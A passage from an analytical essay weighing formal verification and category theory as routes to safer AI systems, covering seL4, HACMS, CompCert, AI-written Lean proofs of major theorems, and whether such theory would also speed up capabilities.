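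Theory can also show that something is possible. Dovetail's example is E = mc², from which physicists learned that matter contains enormous amounts of energy long before anyone could release it. Dovetail hopes that a mathematical description of a *corrigible* AI system, one that accepts correction, would likewise give engineers a reason to build a system that fits the description. HACMS partly supports this, because DARPA funded the programme largely on the strength of two existing systems, seL4 and CompCert, a verified compiler. But both were working programs that DARPA could examine, and that is much stronger encouragement than a theorem about a system nobody has built.

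A theory can save effort by showing that an approach is impractical, as chaos theory does for detailed weather forecasts a month ahead. But people can take such results too far. Many verification tools translate their questions into SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. SAT is NP-complete, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula. Dovetail says that people facing such problems generally don't even try exact methods. But researchers kept improving exact SAT solvers. Fisher and colleagues report that the best solver of 2002 needed about 1,000 seconds for 80 competition problems, while the best of 2011 needed 40 seconds on the same machine. If researchers had given up because SAT is NP-complete, modern verification would lack one of its main tools.

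Dovetail expects most of its results to describe behaviour in general terms, for example that the chance of some outcome shrinks exponentially. Spera's counterexample about combined capabilities is useful in this way, because it gives developers a reason to check a team's pooled permissions even though it contains no measurements. But general results can be too weak to act on. Dovetail imagines proving that some training method produces corrigible systems with a probability above zero. A probability of one in a billion would satisfy that theorem, and Dovetail recognises that developers would need a lower bound before they could rely on it.

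### When proofs become cheap

AI has removed much of the labour that made seL4 expensive. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, about 27 times the length of the seL4 proof. Line counts exaggerate the difference, because a later proof of the same theorem was only a seventh as long. In October, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

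For the Fermat proof, people wrote a specification of one line, the statement of the theorem in Lean, as Anthropic explains in its technical account. Mathematicians agree on what that line means. Fisher and colleagues remark that nobody can state concisely what it means for a microkernel to be correct. A specification for an AI system that manages a hospital's medicines would be longer still, and it would depend on measurements and on decisions about acceptable risk. Even when proofs are easy to produce, people therefore still have to choose and check the models and specifications.

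This may make compositional modelling more useful. A pharmacist could check the model of the clinic while an engineer checks the model of the fridge, and the contracts between the models would show what each part assumes about the other. The agents in the Fermat project needed a similar separation, and their early attempts failed because they lost track of the project. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that records which statements depend on which and keeps each statement in a separate file from its proof. An agent could then use a result after reading only its statement, much as an engineer can use a certified machine after reading only its contract.

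Proof attempts can also expose mistakes in a large body of work. Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where its proof had to depart from the published one. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, uses a different argument. A world model could benefit from the same scrutiny, although a proof checker can't detect a wrong measurement of a drain's flow.

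Capable AI may make special mathematical foundations unnecessary. Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, repeated the Fermat experiment without Prove2Me. They gave 1,000 agents ordinary tools, including a shared database and the version-control program Git, and the agents finished in 28.7 hours. If agents can quickly prove that a particular Petri net fits a particular differential equation, modellers may not need a general theory that covers every such pair.

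The experiment supports only part of this argument. The agents started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas already proved in the first project, so they did not have to find the main steps themselves. The experiment shows that they could manage without a specialised platform once somebody had divided up the problem.

Martin and colleagues chose a database that uses the query language SQL partly because Claude already knew SQL. A new categorical language lacks this advantage, since models have seen few examples of it. SQL grew out of Codd's relational model, which Ammann cites as a precedent for a common mathematical foundation. Such a foundation can therefore become useful to people and AI agents who never think about its theory, but SQL had been in use for decades before AI agents began using it.

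When proofs are easy to produce, there is less reason to use category theory to save proof work, and more reason to use any method that makes models easier to check. Category theory has an advantage for checking models only if people find more mistakes in models built with tools such as CatColab than in models written in Lean or ordinary simulation code. Nobody seems to have made that comparison.

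### Would a better theory also speed up capabilities?

Anyone who understood learning well enough to design safer networks could probably design more capable ones too. Symbolica's investors, for instance, were funding a competitor to OpenAI. The training tasks could also make models more capable. Dalrymple expects AI companies to use the programme's tools to improve their models' formal reasoning, and calls this a "win-win". But Anthropic reports that writing Lean seems to help Claude prove new results, so practice at formal proof may make a model better at research in general.

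Supporters can reply that verified software can outlast the model that helped to write it. If the proof's assumptions hold, even a more capable attacker can't use the kinds of flaw that the proof excludes, whereas a general gain in AI ability gives defenders no such lasting benefit. A weaker reply is that AI companies already produce enormous proofs with their own models, so one more set of tasks would hardly speed them up. That is plausible, but it also implies that the tasks would hardly make the models better at verification.

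The objection matters more for some routes than for others. It has little force against a proof about a microkernel or a simulation of an institution, since neither shows how to train a stronger model. The categorical account of backpropagation has so far only reproduced existing algorithms, so it hasn't sped up work on capabilities or safety. The objection is most serious for new architectures. Companies would adopt a network that learned much faster even if its structure guaranteed nothing about safety, probably before anyone had worked out how to make it safe.

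### Could engineers do without category theory?

The successes described above give critics a good argument that category theory is unnecessary. HACMS used a tool called AGREE, which proves properties of a whole system from assume-guarantee contracts on its parts. It also used a component platform called CAmkES, in which engineers describe the parts and their connections, and the software generates the connecting code. For one common type of connection, the seL4 researchers showed that CAmkES could also generate proofs that this code is correct.

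Klein and colleagues on the seL4 team also transferred proofs from a simple system to a detailed one, as engineers do with a simulation map. They proved that the kernel's abstract specification keeps data confidential, then carried the result over to the code. This took about 41 person-months. They estimate that a direct proof about the code would have taken at least 20 person-years.

The CompCert compiler is further evidence that dividing a system into parts saves work. It translates programs in more than ten separate passes, each with its own proof. Fisher and colleagues report that CompCert took three person-years, compared with 13 for seL4, and suggest that this division is one reason. Another is that a compiler's correctness is easier to state. None of these projects needed a general categorical theory of systems to get the benefit.

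Defenders can point out that seL4 already used some category theory. Its proofs describe the kernel's code with *state monads*, which represent each step of a program as a function from the current state to a result and a new state, with a rule for running one step after another. Computer scientists adapted monads from category theory around 1990, and the first full proof of seL4 appeared in 2009. An abstract idea did help make a helicopter more secure, but that took more than 25 years, and the engineers at Boeing didn't need to know about it.

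HACMS also left a gap that a common framework might close. It combined several languages and proof tools, and *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the link between the proofs and the security analysis of the whole vehicle remained informal. DOTS is meant for such problems. But the seL4 researchers thought they could close the gap with more work on their existing tools, and AI agents can now do much of that work.
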